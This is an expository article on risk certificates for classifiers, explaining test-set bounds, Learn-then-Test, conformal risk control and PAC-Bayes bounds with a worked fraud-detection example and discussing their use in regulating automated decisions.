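# Risk certificates for algorithmic decision systems: statistical bounds on error and their use in governance

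## What a risk certificate is and why it was proposed for governance

A risk certificate is a statement that, with a given level of confidence, a classifier's error rate on a specified population is at most a specified number. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as moles into malignant and benign. The mathematics comes from statistical learning theory, which studies what one can conclude about other cases from a finite set of examples. Machine-learning researchers developed these error bounds mainly to understand and compare their own methods. Since 2021, several authors have proposed that authorities also use the bounds when deciding which automated systems may make decisions about people.

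### From a test score to a bound

Suppose a benefits agency uses a classifier to flag claims for fraud investigation. The agency draws 1,000 claims at random, investigators establish which are fraudulent, and they find that the classifier got 30 wrong. The loss is the penalty for a single decision, here 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 if it is right. The classifier's empirical risk is its average loss on a finite sample. In this example, that is the share of errors, or 3%.

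The agency cares more about the claims that nobody has looked into. For those the relevant quantity is the risk, or true error rate: the expected loss on a random case from a stated population, which for right-or-wrong decisions is the probability of error. With h for the classifier, X for a claim, Y for its true status and n for the size of the sample, the two quantities are

L(h) = P(h(X) ≠ Y)  (risk)

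L̂(h) = (errors in the sample) / n  (empirical risk)

Nobody can compute L(h), because that would require knowing the true status of every claim in the population. L̂(h) is easy to compute but depends on which claims happen to be sampled. If the true error rate were exactly 3%, about one sample in twenty would contain fewer than 20 errors or more than 40.

A certificate puts a ceiling B, computed from the sample, in place of the bare score. For the agency B comes to 4.1%. That is, rounded up, the error rate at which only 5% of samples would contain as few as 30 errors; at any higher rate so lucky a sample would be rarer still. The guarantee behind B is

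P(L(h) ≤ B) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability runs over repeated draws of the sample and 1 − δ is the confidence level, here 95%. The guarantee needs an i.i.d. sample, which means cases drawn independently from one and the same population. A thousand claims from one office in one week would not do if the agency wants a bound for the whole country. In a simple test like this one, the developers must also have finished the classifier without any knowledge of the 1,000 claims.

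A valid bound can be too loose to be useful. A bound is vacuous if it rules nothing out, such as "at most 100%", which is true of any classifier. A tight bound is close enough to the true risk to tell the reader what that risk is. Many bounds fall between the two. A bound of 40% on the agency's classifier would not be vacuous, but the agency could almost certainly get an error rate below 40% by never flagging anyone, because its error rate would then equal the share of fraudulent claims.

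The six parts of a full certificate are the version of the system, the loss, the population, the sample, the confidence level and the bound. A certificate for the agency might read as follows.

> With 95% confidence, version 4 of the claims classifier, with its flagging cut-off unchanged, errs on at most 4.1% of all claims filed with the agency between January and June 2026. An error is either flagging an honest claim or failing to flag a fraudulent one, and the two count equally. After the developers had finished version 4, the agency drew 1,000 of these claims independently and at random. Investigators established the true status of each, and the classifier was wrong on 30.

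The 4.1% bound means little without the other details in the certificate. It applies only to the classifier that was tested, and retraining produces a different one. The same 30 errors give a bound of about 4.5% at 99% confidence, so two bounds can be compared only if the confidence level of each is known. The bound would be the same whether all 30 errors were honest people put under investigation or frauds that went undetected. It also limits only the average error rate, so the rate for a particular group, such as self-employed claimants, could be several times higher without making the certificate false.

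### What the 95% refers to

The certificate's 95% describes the procedure of drawing a sample, counting errors and computing a bound. Over many repetitions, this procedure yields a false bound at most 5% of the time. It is a mistake to read the 95% as the probability that version 4 has an error rate below 4.1%, because its error rate on the stated population is a fixed number that either exceeds 4.1% or does not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to such errors, lists this misreading as a common fallacy about confidence intervals, and adds that even the long-run figure holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls it the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" and attributes it to confusing what one knows before seeing the data with what one knows afterwards.

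In an extreme case where every classifier submitted to an authority has a true error rate of 5%, about one in 800 will, by luck, make 30 or fewer errors on 1,000 test cases and so earn a bound of 4.1% or less. All of those certificates are false, even though the procedure is working correctly. To calculate the probability that a particular certificate is true, the authority would also need a prior distribution, which describes how common different error rates are among such classifiers and can't be obtained from the 1,000 cases alone.

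People with statistical training make the mistake too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including clinicians, statisticians and teachers of methodology. Misunderstandings were widespread in all groups, and participants often mistook confidence intervals for probability statements about the true value. The review left out studies of laypeople, who are unlikely to do better. An official who reads a certificate is therefore likely to make the same mistake unless a plain explanation appears next to the number.

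Lytsy and colleagues recount that Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who introduced confidence intervals in 1934, meant them to guide behaviour over the long run, not to establish the truth of a single case. This suits an authority that handles hundreds of certificates, because it can expect no more than about 5% of them to be false if the assumptions hold. But the 5% applies to all the certificates it receives, and the share of false ones may be higher among those it selects for their low bounds.

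### Where the idea came from

In the 1990s, most theoretical error bounds were worst-case guarantees that a researcher could calculate before seeing any data. Because they held for every possible population, they were nearly always far too pessimistic. Freund (1998), in *Self Bounding Learning Algorithms*, proposed calculating the bound from the training data instead and having the learning algorithm output it with the classifier.

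Freund illustrates the gain with programs that grow decision trees by choosing, at each step, the split of the data that scores best. If one split wins by a wide margin every time, a fresh training sample would almost certainly lead to the same tree, so the bound has to account for only that tree rather than every tree the program could have grown. The developer also doesn't need to hold back any data for testing. However, the most general version of the method would need exponentially more computing time and memory than the original algorithm. Freund reduced both to a level similar to the original's only for a narrower family of algorithms.

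For neural networks, the bounds remained useless for longer. Langford and Caruana (2001) remark in *(Not) Bounding the True Error* that the known bounds often amounted to "always err", an error rate of 100%. They obtained better bounds by replacing the single trained network with a randomised one, whose weights (the numerical settings that training adjusts) receive a little random noise each time it makes a prediction. They then applied a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the risk of a randomised predictor and can be computed from data also used to train it. On two small problems, with 100 and 200 training examples, their bounds were two to three orders of magnitude lower than the best conventional ones, which exceeded 100%. Langford and Caruana described their bounds as no longer vacuous, but did not call them tight.

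The term "risk certificate" came into wider use with *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2021). They trained randomised networks by minimising PAC-Bayes bounds and reported certificates close to the measured test errors. In the best case, on images of handwritten digits, the certificate was 1.5% and the test error about 1%. They present this as a step towards self-certified learning, which uses all available data both to train a predictor and to certify its risk. *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2021) extended the experiments to more datasets, and other researchers soon adopted the vocabulary, as in *Self-Certifying Classification by Linearized Deep Assignment* (2022). In regulation, by contrast, "self-certification"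 means that a provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use, assesses its own compliance with the law.

In *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) argue that a certificate differs from a traditional guarantee because it is tight, whereas a traditional guarantee may be valid but too loose to be informative. They propose to call a bound tight when it has the same order of magnitude as the best test error reported for the dataset. This definition is lenient for a regulator, since a bound of 20% would arguably qualify against a test error of 3%, and the agency would learn little from it. They also write that a tight value must be "really very close" to the error probability, and a rule would need this stricter definition.

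*Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* suggests a use for certificates in governance in three sentences. The abstract calls informative, high-confidence certificates crucial for "setting performance standards for algorithmic governance", the introduction remarks that certificates might be useful for that purpose, and the discussion closes on the same thought. The rest of the paper compares bounds on four public datasets. The paper does not name an authority, propose a threshold or explain who would check the numbers. The shorter abstract on the NeurIPS conference website does not mention governance.

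The one reason Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues give for why certificates could be used to set standards is also weaker than it looks. They write that certificates "do not suffer from sampling bias", but a certificate allows for sampling error, the chance variation between samples, and not for sampling bias in the usual sense. If the agency's 1,000 claims all came from districts where fraud is easy to spot, the 4.1% would be as misleading as the 3%.

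### The argument for using certificates in governance

Later authors have supplied much of what those three sentences leave out. None of them states the argument in quite this form, but it can be reconstructed as follows.

1. Whoever decides whether a system may be used needs a claim about how often it will err on cases that nobody has examined yet.
2. A score on a finite test is not such a claim.
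3. A bound on the risk that is valid, tight and open to checking by others is such a claim.
4. So an authority can tie its rules to the bound.

In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, a position paper on the European Union's then-draft AI Act, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) start from the need for claims about unseen cases. They argue that nobody can predict analytically what a large trained model will do, so its behaviour has to be measured on random cases, much as medicine measures the efficacy of drugs in randomised studies. A model that works on three or four inputs may fail on another that lies between them.

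A test score alone does not support such a claim, because it depends partly on which cases happened to be sampled. Researchers already attach error bars to their scores, but Langford (2005) calls the usual method error-prone and recommends a proper test-set bound instead, which is in effect a simple risk certificate. The difference between a good test report and a certificate is therefore smaller than it sounds. The certificate adds an explicit upper limit on the error rate, a confidence level and a population, all of which a careful tester could have reported anyway.

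Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, come closest to the full argument. They observe that the major regulatory frameworks require risk to be acceptable without defining acceptable risk numerically. They propose that an authority set a maximum failure rate and that a statistical test then show whether the system stays below it. (They call this rate δ, which is unrelated to the δ in a confidence level.) Their test covers only part of a system's risk. It starts from cases that the system classifies correctly and estimates how often small random disturbances of the input would make the decision wrong, so the bound does not include errors on undisturbed cases.

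The argument depends mostly on the three adjectives in the third premise. Validity requires that the sampled cases be random draws from the population in which the system will work, and that this population not change much afterwards. Nessler and colleagues therefore want every provider to define an application domain, a description of the intended cases precise enough for someone to draw random ones from it.

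A valid and tight bound can still apply to the wrong error measure, because "err" in the first premise does not specify which measure to use. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin-cancer app with an advertised accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answers "no melanoma" could score about as well. A certificate does not protect against this problem, because that useless program could earn an excellent one. The paper lists fraud detection among the tasks with the same difficulty.

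How well a certificate can be checked depends on who checks it and what they can see. A checker cannot tell from the formula for B whether the 1,000 claims were drawn at random or whether the developers had looked at them beforehand, and the provider usually has an interest in a low number.

Turning the bound into a rule requires a threshold τ, the highest risk that an authority or buyer will accept. Statistics can show that the agency's classifier errs on at most 4.1% of claims, but not whether that rate is acceptable when some of the errors subject honest people to fraud investigations. Levy and Perl treat the choice of τ as a normative one that the authority has to make in public before anyone runs the test.

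## Bounding error with held-out test cases

The simplest way to obtain a certificate is to test the finished classifier on held-out cases, which played no part in building it. The agency's 1,000 claims are held-out cases, and the classifier made 30 errors on them. Two standard formulas give different upper bounds on the risk at 95% confidence. One gives 4.1%, the figure in the agency's certificate, and the other gives about 6.9%.

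### From an error count to a bound

If the claims are independent random draws, each has the same probability p of producing an error, where p is the classifier's unknown risk. The number of errors K then behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin, and the probability of seeing k errors or fewer is

P(K ≤ k) = Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j = 0, …, k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j cases out of n.

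The exact bound comes from trying out values of p. If the true error rate were 3.5%, about 22% of samples would contain 30 errors or fewer, so the agency's result would be unremarkable. At 4% the share drops to 5.8%, and at 4.5% to 1%. It crosses 5% at an error rate of 4.05%, which the agency's certificate rounds up to 4.1%. In general,

B = the largest p for which P(K ≤ k) ≥ δ

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. If the true error rate is 6%, the bound falls below 6% only when the error count is so low that fewer than 5% of samples would have one as low. The same reasoning applies to every other true rate, so the bound falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time, however the classifier works. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) points out that the only assumption one cannot verify is that the cases are independent draws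 from the population.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) explain in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that an "exact" bound is calculated from the true binomial probabilities instead of an approximation. Because error counts are whole numbers, the bound can still be somewhat cautious, with a failure rate that is often a little under δ. The paper also gives a version for a fixed file of cases sampled without replacement. For a sample of 1,000 claims from several hundred thousand, the two versions hardly differ.

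Hoeffding's inequality gives the second bound, which needs only a pocket calculator:

B = L̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For the agency, ln(1/0.05) is about 3.00. Dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0387, so the bound is 3% + 3.87% = 6.87%. This is valid, but much looser than the exact bound of 4.05% from 1,000 claims. With the same 3% share of errors, the agency would need nearly 14,000 claims to get a bound that low from Hoeffding's formula.

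Langford's derivation uses two approximations. The first replaces the binomial sum with a simpler expression, which raises the agency's bound only to about 4.5%. The second produces the square root and causes most of the difference between the two bounds. The margin of 3.87 points would be about the right size for a classifier that errs about half the time, when error counts vary most from sample to sample. Error counts vary much less at low error rates, but the margin stays the same. If the agency had found no errors, Hoeffding's bound would be 3.87% and the exact bound 0.30%.

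The exact Clopper–Pearson bound is never looser than Hoeffding's, as *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) also notes. Any computer can calculate it, so there is little reason to use Hoeffding's formula for right-or-wrong decisions. Hoeffding's formula also covers losses anywhere between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a payment that was wrong, while the Clopper–Pearson bound does not.

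A tighter bound, called a "betting" bound, is also available for these losses. It is based on a hypothetical gambler who bets, case by case, that the losses are lower than some candidate risk. If the true risk were at least that high, the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, so the candidate can be ruled out once this happens. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) compared the three bounds on simulated samples of 200 cases with a true error rate of 10%. At 95% confidence, the average bound was 18.7% with Hoeffding's formula, 15.6% with betting and 14.3% with the exact method.

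The usual error bars treat the error rate as if it followed a normal distribution and add two standard deviations. Langford objects that this method breaks down when the error rate is near zero, as it is for good classifiers. A classifier that makes no errors on 20 test cases, for example, gets error bars of zero width, which implies that its true error rate is exactly zero.

### How many clean cases a low limit takes

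When a test finds no errors, only one term of the binomial sum remains, (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to δ and solving for p gives

B = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ) / n

At 95% confidence the numerator is almost exactly 3, so the bound is about 3 divided by the number of clean cases. Turned round, the formula tells an authority how many clean cases it must ask for to support a threshold τ:

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − τ)) ≈ ln(1/δ) / τ

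The table gives the number of error-free test cases needed for each error limit τ. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 cases. Hoeffding's formula gives ln(1/δ) / (2τ²), which grows with the square of 1/τ and is about 1.5 million cases for the same limit.

| Limit on the error rate | Exact bound, 95% confidence | Exact bound, 99% confidence | Hoeffding, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 922 |
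| 1% | 299 | 459 | 23,026 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 2.3 million |
| One in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10^18 |

These are minimum sample sizes, and a system that meets the error limit may still fail the test. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit in the third row, has only a 22% chance of classifying 2,995 cases without an error. Even at 0.01%, it would fail about one time in four. A provider can plan for this by allowing one error, which raises the requirement to about 4,740 cases, but it must choose this plan before testing. Extending the sample after an error gives the system a second chance to pass, which the 95% confidence level does not account for unless the test uses a method designed for repeated analysis of the data.

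The last row of the table shows a limit proposed for AI. Levy and Perl borrow it from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. They apply it to the camera system of an automatic emergency brake and note that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate in advance how many samples 99% confidence requires. They do not give the number, which is 2.3 × 10^18. At one trial per second, the test would last 73 billion years. The exact bound would require 4.6 billion trials without a failure, which would take 146 years at the same rate.

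Computers can run trials much faster than that. The small image classifier tested in *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) needs 0.27 milliseconds per picture on one graphics processor, so it could process 4.6 billion pictures in about two weeks. The number of trials Hoeffding's inequality requires would still take some 20 million years. Collecting 4.6 billion independent pictures of real traffic with known correct answers remains infeasible. The random disturbances in Levy and Perl's test, here glare, scratches or noise, can turn 1,000 street scenes into a billion trials, but not into a billion independent scenes. Their final bound averages a score over the sampled images and adds Hoeffding's margin, which depends on the number of images. With a million images and a perfect score on each, the margin alone would be 0.15%, about 1.5 million times the limit.

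The units also differ, because the aviation limit is a rate per hour and the test estimates a probability per case. If the brake's camera system classified ten images a second and any error counted as a failure, one failure in a billion hours would mean a failure probability of roughly 3 × 10^−14 per image. The test would then need 36,000 times as many trials.

This arithmetic rules out certifying one-in-a-billion limits by counting errors on cases that people must label or that can be collected only as they occur. It does not show that such reliability is impossible, and aviation does not establish it by counting failures either. Levy and Perl themselves say that certification of conventional aircraft software relies on reviewing the code, analysing its structure and documenting every stage of development. These methods do not carry over easily to neural networks, and mathematical proofs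 about a network's behaviour become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. An authority that wants aviation-grade assurance therefore needs other evidence, such as evidence that a separate safeguard limits the harm when the network fails. Held-out testing can support limits of 1% or 0.1%, the range that matters for the benefits agency.

### The price of choosing among candidates

The bounds so far assume a single classifier, fixed before anyone saw the test results. Suppose instead that the developers submit 20 versions, the agency tests them all on the same 1,000 claims, and it certifies the one with the fewest errors. That version may have done well by luck. If all 20 had true error rates just above 4.05%, and their errors were unrelated, there would be a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one made 30 errors or fewer. The agency would then issue a false certificate, even though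 it had calculated every bound correctly.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted failure rate δ equally among the N candidates, so that each bound uses δ/N. The probability that at least one of the N bounds is false cannot exceed the sum of their individual probabilities, which is N × δ/N = δ. So all the bounds hold at once with 95% confidence, and the agency may pick any version. This holds even if the versions are nearly identical. For 20 versions, the bound for 30 errors rises from 4.05% to 4.85%.

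The agency can avoid the correction by choosing the version on one set of claims and certifying it on another. This needs more labelled claims, and the second set can be used only once. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari warn that if the chosen version fails, even knowing that it failed gives the agency information about the test cases, so a version redesigned in response needs fresh ones.

Gogulapati's experiment shows how the correction affects the bounds when data are scarce. The classifier sorts small pictures into ten categories with 92.9% accuracy. To lower its error rate, it answers only when a reliability score passes a cut-off, and otherwise leaves the picture to a person or a slower model. Gogulapati compared five such scores, each with 21 cut-offs and three sizes of calibration set (the labelled cases used to choose the cut-off), for a total of 315 rules. Each bound therefore used a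 failure rate of 0.05/315, or about 0.016%.

With 250 calibration pictures, the best rules answered 178 and got all of them right. For a single rule fixed in advance, that result would have given a bound of 1.7%. Correcting for 315 rules raised the bound to 4.80%, just under the 5% target. On 10,000 new pictures, the error rate among the answered ones was 0.65%, so the certificate was correct but gave little information about how good the classifier was. For two of the five scores, 250 pictures were too few to certify the 5% target.

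The number of test cases required grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, N. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes 59 test cases without an error for one rule and 171 for 315 rules. Another tenfold increase in the number of rules would add only about 45 cases. The correction matters little to a provider with thousands of labelled cases, but it may prevent one with a few hundred from obtaining a certificate.

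Leaving the correction out is worse. In an audit from June 2026, Zhou and Wang studied selective classification, in which a system declines to decide doubtful cases. Evaluating such a system requires both its error rate on the cases it decides and its coverage, the share of cases it decides, because declining hard cases can lower the error rate. The audit simulated nine settings, combining three underlying error rates (10%, 30% and 50%) with three error budgets (5%, 10% and 20%). In each of 100 trials per setting, a rule chose its cut-off using 200 calibration cases, and the audit then used 5,000 new cases to check whether the system's error rate stayed within budget.

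The uncorrected rule chose the cut-off that decided the most cases while keeping the error rate on the calibration cases within budget. Zhou and Wang call this common practice. With a declared budget of 5%, the rule exceeded it in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on the underlying error rate. The rule has no safety margin, so even a single cut-off that just meets the budget on the sample would exceed it on the population about half the time. Searching through up to 200 cut-offs for the one that decides the most cases also favours cut-offs whose error rate on the sample was low by chance.

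The certified rules used a confidence level of 90% and a correction for 200 cut-offs, and none exceeded a budget in any trial. But with Hoeffding's formula, the system certified no coverage in eight of the nine settings, so it declined every case. At a budget of 10%, the formula requires at least 380 error-free cases. The calibration set had only 200, so even a perfect classifier would have failed. The exact bound requires only 73 error-free cases. Using it raised certified coverage to 54.5% and 48.1% in two of the eight settings, but coverage was less than 5% in two others and zero in the remaining four. Zhou and Wang are right to recommend exact or betting bounds over Hoeffding's, but in most of these settings 200 cases were too few for any method.

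*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) reports similar results. On a dataset with 134 calibration cases, Hoeffding-type bounds had margins of 9 to 16 percentage points, which is most or all of a 10% budget. Even a tight bound cannot make a poor classifier useful. Zhou and Wang tested real detectors of faulty machine sounds that were only slightly better than chance. The certified rules declined almost every case at budgets up to 20%, while the uncorrected rule kept answering some cases and often exceeded its budget.

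### Learn-then-Test

A provider usually has one trained model and many possible settings for it, such as the score above which the agency's classifier flags a claim. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turn the choice of setting into a series of statistical tests:

1. List the candidate settings λ₁, …, λ_N before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each setting, take as the hypothesis to be refuted that its risk is above the limit τ.
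3. Calculate a p-value, the probability of so few errors if the risk were exactly τ. For right-or-wrong decisions this is the binomial sum from the exact bound.
4. Keep the settings whose p-values are small enough after a correction for the number of tests.
5. Choose any of the settings that remain, for whatever reason, or none if the list is empty.

Like the agency's certificate, the result guarantees with confidence 1 − δ that the risk at the chosen setting is at most τ. Suppose the agency's limit is 5% and one setting produces 30 errors on 1,000 claims, which gives a p-value of about 0.0013. With 20 candidates, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so the setting passes. With 50 candidates, the threshold drops to 0.001 and the setting fails.

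A provider can test many settings without dividing δ if it can rank them in advance from most to least likely to pass. It tests them in that order, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. A false certificate can arise only if the first bad setting in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that this approach certifies considerably better settings than the Bonferroni correction. With a more elaborate method of the same family and a δ of 10%, the system exceeded its limits in 10% of random splits of the data, exactly the permitted share, so the method was no stricter than necessary.

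Ordered testing can also fail at the first step. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) used Learn-then-Test for a system that silences false alarms about a dangerous heart rhythm. The aim was 95% confidence that no more than 5% of the silenced alarms were genuine. Testing started at the most cautious cut-off, which silenced no alarms. With no cases to count, the upper bound on the error rate is 100%, so the sequence ended at its first step in 15 of 18 runs.

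They used the Bonferroni correction instead, with 885 combinations of two cut-offs, one for the probability that the alarm was genuine and one for the quality of the signal. When they chose the combination on one part of the data and calculated its corrected bound on another, only 1 of 15 runs earned a certificate. Dropping the second cut-off left 59 candidates, and 6 runs earned one. Choosing the list of candidates on the separate selection data raised the number to 8. The classifier was the same throughout, so the length of a provider's list of settings can determine whether it gets a certificate. An authority that reads the bound should therefore ask how many candidates were on the list.

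### A guarantee that holds only on average

Conformal risk control also picks a setting from calibration data, and it is easy to confuse with Learn-then-Test because both promise to keep the risk below a chosen limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with settings that run from lenient to strict. For losses between 0 and 1, the method takes the most lenient setting at which

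(total loss on the calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ τ

The added 1 treats the next, unseen case as if it were the worst possible. The formula contains no confidence level. The method guarantees that the expected loss on the next case is at most τ, where the expectation averages over both the new case and all the calibration samples that the provider might have drawn.

The two kinds of guarantee lead to different decisions. Suppose the agency counts only flagged honest claims as errors and wants them to make up at most 5% of all claims. Under conformal risk control, it can use a setting that wrongly flags 49 of 1,000 test claims, since (49 + 1)/1,001 is just below 5%. An exact bound at 95% confidence allows at most 38, for a single setting fixed in advance.

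A setting chosen by conformal risk control may therefore exceed the limit quite often. In an experiment on outlining growths in images of the gut, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the average share of each growth that the system missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean was 9.87%, within the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%. Part of that spread comes from measuring each result on only 781 images, but the method does not guarantee that any particular split will stay below the limit. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) likewise cautions that its own guarantee need not hold for every calibration set.

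A bound on average risk guarantees very little about a single system. If we know only that the risk averages at most 5% over possible calibration samples, up to 5% of those samples could produce a system that is always wrong. The best bound that follows at 95% confidence is 100%, which is vacuous. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) therefore uses "certificate" only for the stronger statement that, with confidence 1 − δ, the calibrated system's risk is at most a given number. An authority that approves one system at a time needs this stronger statement. The average may be enough for an authority that oversees hundreds of separately calibrated systems and cares about their combined error rate, and it permits more useful settings.

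Conformal risk control also requires that a stricter setting never increase the loss on any case. Wrongful flags meet this condition because raising the cut-off score for a flag can only reduce them. The agency's total error rate does not, because a higher cut-off also lets more fraud through. When the condition fails, the original method can miss its target by any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to such cases and still guarantees the average loss. Learn-then-Test does not require the condition.

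Some systems use both methods. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for programs that summarise medical documents, uses conformal risk control to limit invented statements, which involves choosing only one setting. Limiting omissions requires choosing two settings together, so for these it uses Learn-then-Test with a fixed order. If such a system reported a 5% limit for each kind of error, the limit on omissions would hold with a stated confidence for the system in use, while the limit on invented statements would hold only on average over calibration samples.

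## Bounding error from the training data

Labelled claims are expensive because an investigator has to establish the true status of every claim that the benefits agency uses for training or testing. An agency with 100,000 labelled claims can spare 1,000 for a test. An agency with only 1,000 in total can't hold out many without leaving too few to learn from, but a small test set gives a loose bound. If it holds out 100 claims and the classifier gets 3 wrong, the exact bound is 7.6%, compared with 4.05% for 30 errors on 1,000 claims.

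The error rate on the training claims can't simply replace a test, because training selects the weights that fit those particular claims. This is the problem of choosing among candidates on a much larger scale. The Bonferroni correction loosens the bound only slightly for 20 versions of a classifier, but a neural network has so many possible weight settings that an equal share of δ for each would be practically zero. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") divide δ unequally. The developer decides before training which weight settings get larger shares, and the bound is tighter if training ends at one of those settings.

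### How a PAC-Bayes bound works

The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a prior Q₀, a probability distribution over the network's weights, without looking at the cases that will certify the network. Usually each weight gets a bell curve around some starting value.
2. Train the network. The result is a posterior Q, a second distribution, with a new centre and width for each weight.
3. Make each prediction with weights drawn afresh from Q. L(Q) is the risk of this randomised predictor, and L̂(Q) is its average loss on the n certifying cases.
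4. Measure how far training has moved Q away from Q₀.
5. Put the loss and the distance into the bound.

The terms "prior" for Q₀ and "posterior" for Q come from Bayesian statistics, but Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues stress that Q₀ is only a reference distribution and that Q need not follow from it by Bayes' rule. The bound still holds if the prior is badly chosen, but it will be loose.

The distance in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

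KL(Q‖Q₀) = average over weights w drawn from Q of ln( Q(w) / Q₀(w) )

The divergence is zero if training changes nothing. If a weight's bell curve keeps its width and shifts by one standard deviation, the divergence grows by 0.5. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation adds 0.005. If the weights are independent, their contributions add up, so a million weights that each shift by a tenth of a standard deviation produce a divergence of 5,000. This is the main reason large networks are hard to certify this way.

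The bound that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call "PAC-Bayes-quadratic" is

L(Q) ≤ ( √( L̂(Q) + K/2n ) + √( K/2n ) )², where K = KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln( 2√n / δ )

The bound holds with confidence 1 − δ for all posteriors Q at once, so the developer may search for the Q that gives the lowest value.

Suppose a randomised classifier misclassifies 3% of 1,000 claims that were also used to train it, and the divergence is 10. At 95% confidence the logarithm is 7.14, so K is 17.14 and K/2n is 0.0086. The two square roots are 0.196 and 0.093, and squaring their sum gives an upper bound of 8.4% on the classifier's error rate.

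A tighter version of the bound uses the divergence between two error rates:

kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln( (1 − a)/(1 − b) )

The bound is then the largest error rate b for which kl(L̂(Q)‖b) ≤ K/n. No formula gives b directly, but a computer can find it quickly. The quadratic bound follows from this one by a simplifying inequality, so it is never tighter, but a training program can minimise it step by step. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore trained networks with the quadratic bound, among others, and calculated the final certificates with the kl bound. The table shows both bounds for an error rate of 3% on 1,000 claims.

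| Divergence KL(Q‖Q₀) | Quadratic bound | kl bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 27.1% | 17.8% |
| 1,000 | above 100% | 69% |

Even with a divergence of zero, the kl bound of 5.5% is looser than the exact test-set bound of 4.05%. About half a percentage point of the difference comes from replacing the binomial sum with a simpler expression, and one point comes from the term 2√n inside the logarithm.

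The table treats L̂(Q) as known. In practice, nobody can average over every possible setting of the weights, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues sampled 150,000 networks from Q and added a small margin for sampling error. The margin has a 1% failure probability, which combines with a δ of 2.5% to give their certificates a confidence level of 96.5%.

### The first useful certificates for neural networks

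In 2001, Langford and Caruana obtained non-vacuous bounds for tiny networks. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) extended the approach to networks with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples by minimising the bound itself during training.

The bounds were still far from tight. In 2018, Dziugaite and Roy reported results on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. A network with a test error of 12% had a certificate of 21%, and a more accurate network, with a test error of 6%, had a certificate of 65%. In 2021, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reached a certificate of 2.8% for a network of the same design with a test error of 2.0%. The table gives this result with others from the same experiments, including results on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten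 categories.

| Data and network | Prior | Certificate | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | random starting weights | 31.6% | 9.2% |
| MNIST, fully connected | trained on half the data | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional | random starting weights | 21.7% | 5.1% |
| MNIST, convolutional | trained on half the data | 1.55% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | trained on 70% of the data | 16.7% | 14.8% |

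These figures are dated, since the largest network had about 13 million weights, but they show where the improvement came from. The low certificates all depend on a prior trained on part of the data. That part can't also be used to certify the network, so the empirical risk came from the remaining images. In the convolutional MNIST network, the prior was trained on half the data and already had a test error of 1.04%, the same as the final randomised predictor. Almost all the learning had taken place before the PAC-Bayes step, and the other half of the data served much as a test set would.

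García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, draw this conclusion for CIFAR-10, arguing that a trained prior makes the method equivalent to an ordinary split into training and test data, with the PAC-Bayes machinery as added complexity. (Shawe-Taylor was also an author of the 2021 paper.) Their claim is slightly too strong, because the PAC-Bayes step could improve the classifier, although it loosened the bound. With a 9-layer network and half the data in the prior, one training method lowered the test error from 25.2% to 23.1% but gave a certificate of 37.3%. A method that left the test error at about 25% gave a certificate of 29.0%.

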